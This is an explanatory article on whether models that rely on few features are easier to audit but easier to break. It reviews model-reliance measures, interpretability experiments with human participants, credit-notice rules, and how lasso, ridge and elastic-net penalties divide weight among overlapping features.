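# Relying on few features or many: auditability, robustness and whether they conflict

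## What is the claimed trade-off?

A machine-learning model bases its decisions on features of its input. A spam filter looks for certain words, a lender's model uses data such as income and credit history, and an image classifier responds to outlines, surface patterns or colour. Some models rely on a handful of features for nearly every decision, while others combine small contributions from thousands. Researchers have long suspected that a model that depends on few features is easier to check but one that depends on many is harder to break, so a designer has to give up some of one advantage to get the other. This trade-off would matter in malware detection, spam filtering and lending, where somebody must answer for the model's decisions and somebody else would profit from fooling it.

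### Features, reliance and attributions

A feature is anything a model uses to make a decision, such as an input column, a word, a visual cue, or a direction inside a neural network (a pattern of activity across many of its units). A result about words may not hold for directions inside a network. Drebin, an Android malware detector, uses simple features that each record whether an app contains a certain string, such as a request for permission to send text messages.

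Feature reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone changes or removes a feature. Reliance is concentrated when most of the output depends on a few features, and distributed when the output depends a little on each of many. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made a closely related idea measurable. Take a finished model and compute its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. Then scramble one feature by swapping its values between cases, so that the values keep their usual spread but carry no information about the answer, and compute the loss again:

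model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss with the feature intact

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles, which counts as heavy reliance. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model has learned a relationship in the wrong direction, so that noise reduces its loss. Because the ratio measures changes in error, it doesn't detect a feature that changes many outputs without making them worse on average.

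Two models can predict the same data about equally well while relying on different features. Fisher and colleagues study this by considering every model in a class whose loss falls within a small margin of a reference model's. A designer can choose which features to rely on only because these models differ. The same method can help with auditability, which here means how well an outsider can find out what a model relies on, predict its outputs and detect its errors. Fisher and colleagues could not inspect COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, so they computed the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores.

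Reliance is harder to measure in images, because texture can't be swapped between two photographs the way a column's value can be swapped between two rows of a table. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one visual cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed texture away, but only 28% after they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. This suggests that the network relies more on shape, though shuffling may also do more overall damage to a picture than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, compared the two kinds of suppression at levels that blurred the boundaries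 between categories about equally, and found that all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed. They also replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion, so the matching is not the only difference between the studies. A claim that a model relies on a feature is incomplete without a description of how strongly the experimenters suppressed it.

Both teams also distinguish relying on a cue from preferring it. In an older test, experimenters show a network an image with the outline of a boat and the texture of a chair, and see whether it labels the image a boat or a chair. The test shows which cue dominates when the two conflict, but reveals little about how much ordinary recognition depends on either.

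An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction. For a model that adds up weighted features, a natural attribution is the weight times the feature's value in that case. Drebin uses attributions to show its users the strings that contributed most to a verdict. Attribution can differ from reliance, because a feature that is rare in the data may decide one case on its own and hardly affect the average over all cases.

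### The claim in three links

The concern about relying on too few features predates the claimed trade-off. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, warned against putting too much weight on any single feature, however informative it looks in training. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, went further, arguing that sparsity, meaning many weights of exactly zero, makes a classifier more susceptible to corrupted features. They preferred dense classifiers, which spread their reliance over more features.

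Demontis, Melis and colleagues stated this trade-off explicitly in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), while trying to make Drebin harder to evade. They concluded that there is "an implicit trade-off between security and sparsity". They argued that a sparse model describes its decision rule efficiently, but that an attacker may evade it by manipulating a few features. A secure model uses many features, some perhaps redundant, but this makes its representation dense.

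What they set against security was sparsity, and sparsity is not yet auditability. In a companion paper, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, listed interpretable decisions among the attractions of sparse weights, next to lower processing time and memory use. Neither paper tests whether a person understands the sparse classifier any better. The popular version of the claim therefore needs three links:

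- The audit link: a model that uses fewer features is easier to audit.
- The brittleness link: a model that uses fewer features is easier to break.
- The choice link: a designer must therefore give up some auditability to gain robustness, or the reverse.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The audit link has some direct support. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) restricted a network's final decision layer to its five to ten most heavily weighted features. Those features largely reproduced the model's behaviour when the layer was sparse, but not when it was dense. On language tasks, the dense model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so an auditor who read only its top features would have been misled. A short list is therefore faithful to a sparse model, though whether people then do anything useful with the list is a separate question.

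The claimed link between relying on few features and being brittle looks weaker. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compared two ways of compressing images before classification, one that mixes all pixels and one that mixes only some. The second, sparse method was more robust to attack, which is the opposite of what the link predicts.

The choice link does not follow from the other two, even if both are true as tendencies. Sparse models could be more brittle on average while some are still robust, because which features a model keeps can matter as much as how many. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) offers a small example. It uses images of digits whose colour correlates with the label during training but not later. Two feature-selection methods reached nearly the same sparsity (0.969 and 0.966), but the one trained on perturbed inputs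 was more accurate once the colours changed.

### Two scorers

Two toy models make the terms precise. Each computes a weighted sum of 100 features with values between 0 and 1. Scorer A puts weight 1 on one feature and 0 on the other 99, while scorer B puts weight 0.01 on every feature. When all the features equal 1, both scores are 1. Changing the one feature A uses to 0 then lowers A's score to 0, whereas changing any single feature to 0 lowers B's score to 0.99.

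A norm is a way to state the size of a list of numbers, here the weight vector w. The ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖1, adds up the absolute values. The ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖w‖∞, is the largest absolute value. With d for the number of features, Demontis and colleagues define two scores in the companion paper:

sparsity S = (number of zero weights) / d

evenness E = ‖w‖1 / (d ‖w‖∞)

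Evenness runs from 1/d, when a single weight is not zero, up to 1, when all weights have the same absolute size.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1 | √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sparsity S | 99/100 = 0.99 | 0/100 = 0 |
| Evenness E | 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01 | 1/(100 × 0.01) = 1 |

The scorers have the same ℓ1 norm, but their ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of 100. Much of the later argument about which attacks hurt which model depends on this difference.

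S limits E but does not determine it. If k weights differ from zero, their absolute values sum to at most k times the largest, so E is at most k/d, which is 1 − S. A very sparse model must therefore be uneven, but a dense model can be uneven too. For example, a model with a weight of 0.505 on one feature and 0.005 on each of the other 99 has no zero weights, so S = 0, the same as scorer B, yet E is about 0.02, close to scorer A. When all features equal 1, losing the top feature removes about half of this model's score. Common training methods can produce such models. Dekel and Shamir point out that learning algorithms with the common ℓ2 penalty may concentrate weight on the features that contribute most. The penalty also does not push weights to zero.

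The weights in the toy example measure reliance only if the features share a scale and vary. If A's one feature equaled 1 in every case, scrambling it would change nothing, and Fisher and colleagues' ratio would show no reliance. Evenness also treats every possible manipulation alike, which is misleading when an attacker can add things but not remove them, as Demontis and colleagues found with malicious PDF files. A and B need not be equally accurate either. If only one feature tracks the truth, B dilutes it with 99 others, and if all 100 carry a little independent evidence, A ignores nearly all of the available information.

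### Few of what?

"This model uses few features" can mean at least three things, and papers that seem to disagree are sometimes counting different ones.

The simplest count, S, is the number of features the whole model uses, which is one for A and 100 for B.

We can also count how many features it takes to explain one decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender's model that refuses a large loan because the applicant has no credit history. The model also takes into account that the applicant has a job, a bank account and no criminal record, but changing the credit history entry alone would reverse the decision. Sun and colleagues find that many ordinary models behave this way even though nobody made them sparse. They want explanations to be short because, by a familiar estimate, people can hold about seven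 items in mind, give or take two, and an applicant only needs to hold the items that decided one application.

The last count is how many of a neural network's components carry the computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then deleted parts of each model until only the circuit for a given task remained. At equal performance, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

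One of these circuits has few internal parts but depends on many inputs. It decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, using 7 nodes and 4 connections. It works by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so each earlier token shifts the result a little. Gao and colleagues saw from the circuit diagram that a long enough list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Concentrating the computation in so few parts made this weakness easy to find, but the same trick also worked on dense models of similar capability.

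Small circuits do not make every part readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on fresh text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This large gap supports the link between sparsity and auditability at the level of components, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short rule that holds up. Gao and colleagues report that, at a fixed size, models with this kind of sparsity predict text less well, which is a loss of capability and leaves the question of robustness open.

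### Robust against what?

"Harder to break" needs the same care, because at least four different things can go wrong with a model's inputs.

In a sparse attack, an attacker changes a few features, each possibly by a lot. Spammers, for example, want to swap as few words as possible because the message must still get their pitch across. In a dense attack, the attacker changes nearly all the features, each by a little. Demontis and colleagues model the attacker's effort with the ℓ1 norm of the change for sparse attacks and the ℓ2 norm for dense ones (other researchers cap the ℓ∞ norm for dense attacks instead). On an image, a dense attack looks like a slight blur and a sparse attack like scattered specks.

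Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can occur without an attacker. Globerson and Roweis give the example of the word "hurricane", which may identify spam very reliably in one season's mail and be useless for identifying it in the next. The filter still detects the word correctly, but the word's connection to spam has changed.

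In the reverse case, the connection holds but the input is missing or faulty. A few of a camera's pixels may die, a patient's insurance may not cover a test that a diagnostic system expects, or a blood sample may be contaminated. Dekel and Shamir also describe a fingerprint lock whose scanner has been smudged by a user's greasy fingers. The smudge ruins every feature under it at once, so spreading reliance over many features gives little protection if they are all in the same spot.

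Early work often treated these threats as the same. Globerson and Roweis represent both the dead pixel and the outdated word as a feature set to zero. This suits the pixel, but an outdated word may become misleading rather than just uninformative, and a model built to survive deletions is not guaranteed to handle that. Dekel and Shamir assume that an adversary picks which features fail, while granting that in many natural settings nobody does. Their assumption protects against the worst case, but it may also mean guarding against accidents that seldom happen.

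Protecting a model against one threat may not protect it against another, and may even make it more vulnerable to the other. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) discusses earlier work that described an explicit trade-off between robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to distribution shift. Its own results include that trade-off, but also regimes in which adversarial perturbations improve a model's performance under shift.

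## Do people audit a model better when it uses fewer features?

Testing whether people audit a model better when it uses fewer features requires experiments on people. An auditor may want to predict a model's output, notice its mistakes, find a feature that it should not use, or explain to someone why they were turned down. Using fewer features clearly helps auditors predict the output. The evidence for the other tasks is much weaker, and in some experiments people who could see how a small model worked were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who could not.

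### The case for models small enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for small models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper argues against attaching explanations to black boxes, meaning models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. Such an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. It must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten. Rudin would rather courts, hospitals and lenders used models that people can read directly. For data in columns, though perhaps not in other domains, Rudin treats sparsity as a useful measure of readability, citing the same limit of about seven items as Sun and colleagues.

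Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. The long questionnaire also leads to errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance that all 130 are correct is 0.99^130, or about 27%. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this, but a judge who could read the model would see the omission.

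The usual objection is that a small model must be less accurate. Rudin's answer relies on a set of about equally accurate models, like the one Fisher and colleagues searched. Its name, the Rashomon set, comes from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L is the average loss, f* is the best model in the class and ε is a small margin. Rudin and colleagues search this set for a short model.

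*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists. If the set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar functions, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, then each neighbourhood contains at least one simple function. For example, a neighbourhood around a wiggly curve also contains smoother curves. Because the simple function is in the Rashomon set, it predicts nearly as well as the best model.

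*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes the set's large size to noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict that from the records. When outcomes are this noisy, complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler classes, where a larger share of the models score about equally well.

The guarantee is that a simple model exists, but the best sparse model can be extremely hard to compute. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore suggests first running many different algorithms, which is easier. If they all perform about equally well, the set of good models may be large and the search may be worthwhile. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a success on data that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, supplied for a competition to explain black boxes.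 A single small decision tree reached about 72% accuracy, comparable to the best black boxes, although the organisers had believed that no readable model could match them.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems. Image labels have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and very complicated networks do outperform simpler models in vision and language. The argument therefore applies much better to lending and bail than to chatbots. It also concerns only average loss on familiar data. Two models with the same loss may respond differently to an attacker or a shift in the data, so the argument removes one supposed drawback of using few features but does not change the link to brittleness.

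### The apartment experiments

None of this shows that people audit a model better when it uses fewer features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 3,800 people in four preregistered online experiments.

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had help from a linear model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and they saw either its workings or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everybody saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference between the four groups came from how the model looked rather than how good its predictions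 were.

The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. After ten practice apartments, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its real prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
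|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Using fewer features helps people predict a model's output mainly when they can also see how the model works. Going from eight features to two halved people's error in guessing the model's prediction when they could see its workings, but reduced the error by only about a seventh when they couldn't. With eight features, people who saw all the coefficients did somewhat worse than people who saw none.

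This skill didn't help people use the model better. People who could see how the two-feature model worked followed its predictions no more closely than those who used the eight-feature model with its workings hidden (p = 0.5). Following the two-feature model would have made their estimates more accurate, since its error on these apartments averaged about $178,000, well below any group's average error.

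The last two apartments tested whether people notice mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which was far too much for such an odd layout. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

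Showing the model's workings caused the harm, and the effect of the number of features is less clear. Tables in the 2018 version by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues give p-values of 0.29, 0.045 and 0.001 for the effect of the number of features on results for this apartment in the first three experiments. The researchers did not consider the effect strong, and they used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment.

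In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw any model, and those who then saw the model's workings were no longer at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the display of coefficients had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the workings priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. These results are consistent with information overload, and they suggest that flagging odd cases may help people detect errors more than simplifying the model does.

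The participants were laypeople who priced one apartment after another, which is not how a professional auditor works. The researchers did something closer to an audit when they read the coefficients, saw that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and designed apartments that would expose this flaw. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Rudin describes a similar case from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum turned into a probability, and power engineers who discussed the simple model with the team helped to find problems in the data. A small model therefore seems to help people who study the model itself to find where it would fail, but it helps much less, if at all, when they only review its predictions case by case.

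### Do shorter explanations help?

Other studies fairly consistently find that people prefer shorter explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared justifications for a scheduling decision. About 64% found a justification with two reasons easier to understand than one with three, and the preference was stronger when the alternative had four. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

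But a person can like an explanation without learning much from it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) asked people to work out what a model would do after its input changed, and found that their ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), the number of features had no detectable effect on whether people could tell which model was more accurate (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). This is compatible with the apartment experiments, because predicting a model's output and judging its quality are different tasks.

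Some evidence does link explanation length to performance. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a human study by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations built from concepts (visual attributes that people can name). The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. The 2025 survey also mentions a study of 25 people in which removing irrelevant features was one of three changes that improved people's mental picture of an AI system. But it also reports a study of 70 people who performed about equally well with a little information or a lot, and it notes that results in this field are often inconsistent. The safest reading is that very long explanations hurt, but that shortening an explanation that is already fairly short doesn't reliably help.

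### Finding a feature the model should not use

A short list of features should make a forbidden one easy to spot, but only if it appears under a recognisable name, and pixels don't have such names. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a text tag or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes switched its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time. This is an extreme case of relying on few features, since one cue can override everything else in the picture.

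They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw heat maps of the pixels that mattered most, some saw scores for named concepts, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The median ratings for the defective model were:

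| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat warier, but only those who had both a warning and named concepts rejected the model. In separate tests, the heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, argues that explanations can contain information about unknown spurious signals but that users often cannot see it. Concentrating the model's reliance on one cue did not make the cue easy to find unless people knew what to look for and had a display that named it.

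Data in named columns avoid this difficulty but introduce another, because a permitted feature can act as a proxy for a forbidden one. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS uses only age and past crimes, and Rudin notes that both correlate with race in all the datasets her team has used. The model's predictions can still differ by race even though race is not one of its features. To measure that difference, an auditor needs data on race rather than a shorter list of features. An auditor also can't tell from the list whether the training method chose a feature over a near-duplicate more or less arbitrarily.

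Rudin is probably right that a readable model would let a judge see that the score leaves out the current crime. It is less certain that the judge would correct for the omission properly. In the apartment experiments, people who could see that the two-feature model left out bedrooms still followed its inflated price too closely. Leaving factors out can also make a model harder to defend. A pollster who adjusts for voters' education uses a model with more factors than one who doesn't, but can more easily explain why the sample should resemble the electorate.

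### Giving a reason to the person refused

American credit law is a practical case in which an audit presumes few factors. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a July 2026 manual from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes the current duty. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reason or tell the applicant of the right to ask for it within 60 days. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade body America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

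The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness (the example is the age of a car). The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. The notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so an applicant can receive a lawful reason and still not know what to change.

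To explain a decision based on a credit score, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This assumes few reasons per decision but does not require the model to use few features. According to the CFPB's manual, the regulation neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis.

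The method works badly when a model relies evenly on many features and an applicant falls a little short on all of them. Suppose people who just pass average 0.9 on every feature and the applicant has 0.4 on every feature. The toy scorers A, which uses one feature, and B, which uses 100 equally, both score the applicant 0.5 points below those people. One reason accounts for the whole shortfall with A, but each feature accounts for only 0.005 with B, so four reasons together cover 0.02, or 4% of it. All four would be true, but an applicant who fixed them would barely change B's score. Real cases are often less extreme, since a single decision can have a short explanation even when the model uses many features.

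These notices are also of little use against proxies. A lender can truthfully name a factor that stands in for race or sex, and the notice would not show the connection. Regulation B, which implements the act, used to include an "effects test" for whether a neutral-looking factor had discriminatory results. In April 2026 the CFPB removed that test and stated that unequal effects alone do not create liability under the act. Its examiners no longer follow the procedures for finding such effects.

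## What do sparsity penalties do when features overlap?

Two features often carry nearly the same information, such as the readings of two thermometers in one tank or the activity of two genes that work together. A model can predict well from either one, so the data hardly determine how it should divide its reliance between them. The division depends largely on the penalty, a term that the designer adds to the training objective to keep the weights small.

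### How three penalties divide weight

Take a linear model with weights w, trained on n cases, where case i has features xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. Half its average squared error is

error(w) = (1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Three common methods minimise this error plus a penalty, whose strength the designer sets with λ:

- Lasso: error(w) + λ‖w‖1
- Ridge: error(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖2²
- Elastic net: error(w) + λ1‖w‖1 + (λ2/2)‖w‖2²

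The lasso sets some weights to exactly zero, and ridge almost never does. Suppose there is one feature, scaled so that its average square is 1, and that training without a penalty would give it a positive weight z. Raising the weight from 0 to a tiny amount t lowers the error by about zt. The lasso's penalty rises by λt, so the sum of error and penalty falls only if z is larger than λ. Ridge's penalty rises by (λ/2)t², which is negligible next to zt when t is tiny, so the sum always falls. The lasso's final weight is z − λ, or 0 if z is below λ, and ridge's is z/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, a feature with z = 0.08 gets a weight of 0 from the lasso and 0.073 from ridge.

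Patrick Breheny, a statistician at the University of Iowa, gives an example in his lecture notes with two identical features and two cases. Both features and the correct answer equal 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. If λ is below 1, any two non-negative weights that add up to 1 − λ minimise the lasso's objective. At λ = 0.1, the pairs (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.2, 0.7) are equally good, because they all make the same predictions and have an ℓ1 norm of 0.9.

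Ridge has a single solution because its squared penalty penalizes uneven splits more than even ones. The squares of 1 and 0 sum to 1, while the squares of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 0.5. Each feature gets a weight of 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.476 at λ = 0.1 and approaches 0.5 as the penalty weakens. The elastic net also splits the weight evenly, giving each feature (1 − λ1)/(2 + λ2), or 0.43 when both penalties are 0.1. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) calls this a grouping effect, meaning that strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. The elastic net can still drop a whole group of useless features, so it combines some of the lasso's sparsity with ridge's even split.

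Real features are rarely exact copies, and small differences usually break the lasso's tie. Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group, and Faletto and Bien (2022) gave what they believe is the first proof in *Cluster Stability Selection*. In their setting, a hidden signal affects the outcome. The analyst sees two proxies for the signal, each with a little independent noise added, and a third feature with a slightly weaker effect of its own. As λ gradually falls from a value high enough to keep all weights at zero, one proxy enters the model first and the third feature enters next. The third feature enters before the second proxy because the first proxy already accounts for most of what the second could explain. As the sample grows and the proxies become more alike, each proxy's chance of entering first approaches a half.

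### When one copy fails

Suppose a model has to report a tank's temperature from two thermometers that agreed perfectly in training. Measure temperature as a deviation from its average, with variance 1, and make the penalty so weak that the weights add up to almost exactly 1. A typical lasso model puts all the weight on thermometer 1, and ridge puts 0.5 on each. Later a thermometer goes dead, so that it always reads 0, or becomes noisy, with random errors of variance v. The average squared errors are then:

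| What goes wrong | All weight on thermometer 1 | 0.5 on each |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1 goes dead | 1 | 0.25 |
| Thermometer 2 goes dead | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both go dead | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer 1 becomes noisy | v | 0.25v |
| Both become noisy, independently | v | 0.5v |
| Both pick up the same noise | v | v |

The even split lowers the worst error from a single failure from 1 to 0.25. It also lowers the expected error, even though using two thermometers means more parts can fail. If each thermometer has an independent 10% chance of going dead, the expected error is 0.1 for the concentrated model and 0.055 for the even one. The advantage disappears when both copies fail together, as the features do under Dekel and Shamir's greasy fingerprint. The concentrated model does better if the designer knows in advance which thermometer is unreliable and can leave it out.

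An auditor who reads the lasso model sees one thermometer with all the weight, which is correct because unplugging thermometer 2 would not change any prediction. But thermometer 2 also contains information about the tank, which the auditor can't see from the weights, and next month's retrained model might use it instead. The auditor learns more about the tank from the ridge model, which gives weight to both thermometers. However, ridge can make an important signal look minor. With ten identical thermometers, each weight would fall to about 0.1, and an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.2 would top a ranked list even though the ten together have five times its weight.

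### What the stability theorem proves

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves that no algorithm that drops redundant features can be uniformly stable, which generalizes the problem of the lasso's arbitrary choice between overlapping features. An algorithm is uniformly stable with bound β if deleting any one training case changes the loss on any possible test case by at most β. A useful bound shrinks as the training set grows. Ridge's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, but *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that the lasso's need not shrink at all.

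The thermometers illustrate the proof. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases like Breheny's, in which both readings match the correct answer, and one odd case in which thermometer 1 reads 0, thermometer 2 reads 1 and the correct answer is 0. At λ = 0.1, the lasso puts a weight of about 0.9 on thermometer 1 and none on thermometer 2, which fits the odd case perfectly without increasing the penalty. If the odd case is deleted, putting 0.9 on thermometer 2 alone is as good as any other split. If the algorithm returns that solution, its prediction for the odd case jumps from 0 to 0.9. A million more ordinary cases would not reduce the jump, because both thermometers read the same in all of them. A rule that always favoured thermometer 1 in a tie would prevent this jump, but would produce the same jump if the two readings in the odd case were swapped.

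Ridge's prediction for the odd case moves only from 0.474 to 0.476. It is stable, in the sense that it depends little on any one training case, but it is wrong both times. The lasso was right as long as it had the odd case to learn from.

The theorem applies to algorithms that drop duplicate features, but an algorithm can set some weights to zero without dropping duplicates. *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* (Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio, 2009) proves that the elastic net is uniformly stable, with a bound that shrinks like 1/n, as ridge's does. Its ℓ1 penalty can still remove useless features, while its ℓ2 penalty spreads weight across duplicates. A designer can therefore get a short list of features without the lasso's instability, although the list will be longer when many features overlap.

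The lasso can be unstable and still predict well. As Wibisono and colleagues explain, uniform stability guarantees that a model's error on its training data is close to its expected error on new data from the same source. The two errors can also be close without uniform stability. In the 2008 paper, Xu and colleagues prove that the lasso's error approaches the lowest that any linear model can achieve as the amount of data grows, provided that the penalty shrinks slowly enough. They also show that the lasso is equivalent to preparing for a certain kind of worst-case noise, so it can be robust to that noise and still be unstable.

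The theorem compares two models trained on almost the same data, whereas a distribution shift changes the data that one trained model receives. It therefore doesn't show that sparse models fail under shift. The lasso's two possible models give the same predictions unless the copies differ. A shift may make the copies differ, but the lasso could have selected either the copy that still works or the one that doesn't, and the theorem doesn't show which is more likely.

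### Voting over subsamples

One remedy for unstable choices is to repeat the choice many times and keep what recurs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed drawing a random half of the data, running the lasso on it, noting which features get nonzero weights, and repeating this about 100 times. The analyst then keeps each feature whose share of the runs reaches a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9. The method limits how many useless features get through. With d features in total, of which the lasso selects q in an average run:

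expected number of useless features kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) d)

For example, with 1,000 features, a threshold of 0.9 and 28 features selected per run, the limit is 784/800, just under one useless feature. The proof assumes that the useless features are statistically interchangeable and that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. Real data may violate the first assumption, though the bound held up well in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's numerical tests.

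They also tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They shuffled 4,082 of the genes across the samples, so any link between those genes and vitamin production was due to chance. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty tuned for prediction, kept 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random from run to run, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) cites a comparison in which stability selection chose features more consistently than the lasso in most scenarios.

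The basic version of stability selection fails when features are near-copies, because different runs select different copies and each copy is selected less often. In Faletto and Bien's setting, each of the two proxies appears in about half the runs, and the weaker third feature appears in nearly all of them. A threshold of 0.9 would then keep the weaker feature and reject both proxies, even though either proxy predicts the outcome better. In a simulation with ten proxies for one strong signal, models built by stability selection predicted worse than the lasso's at most model sizes.

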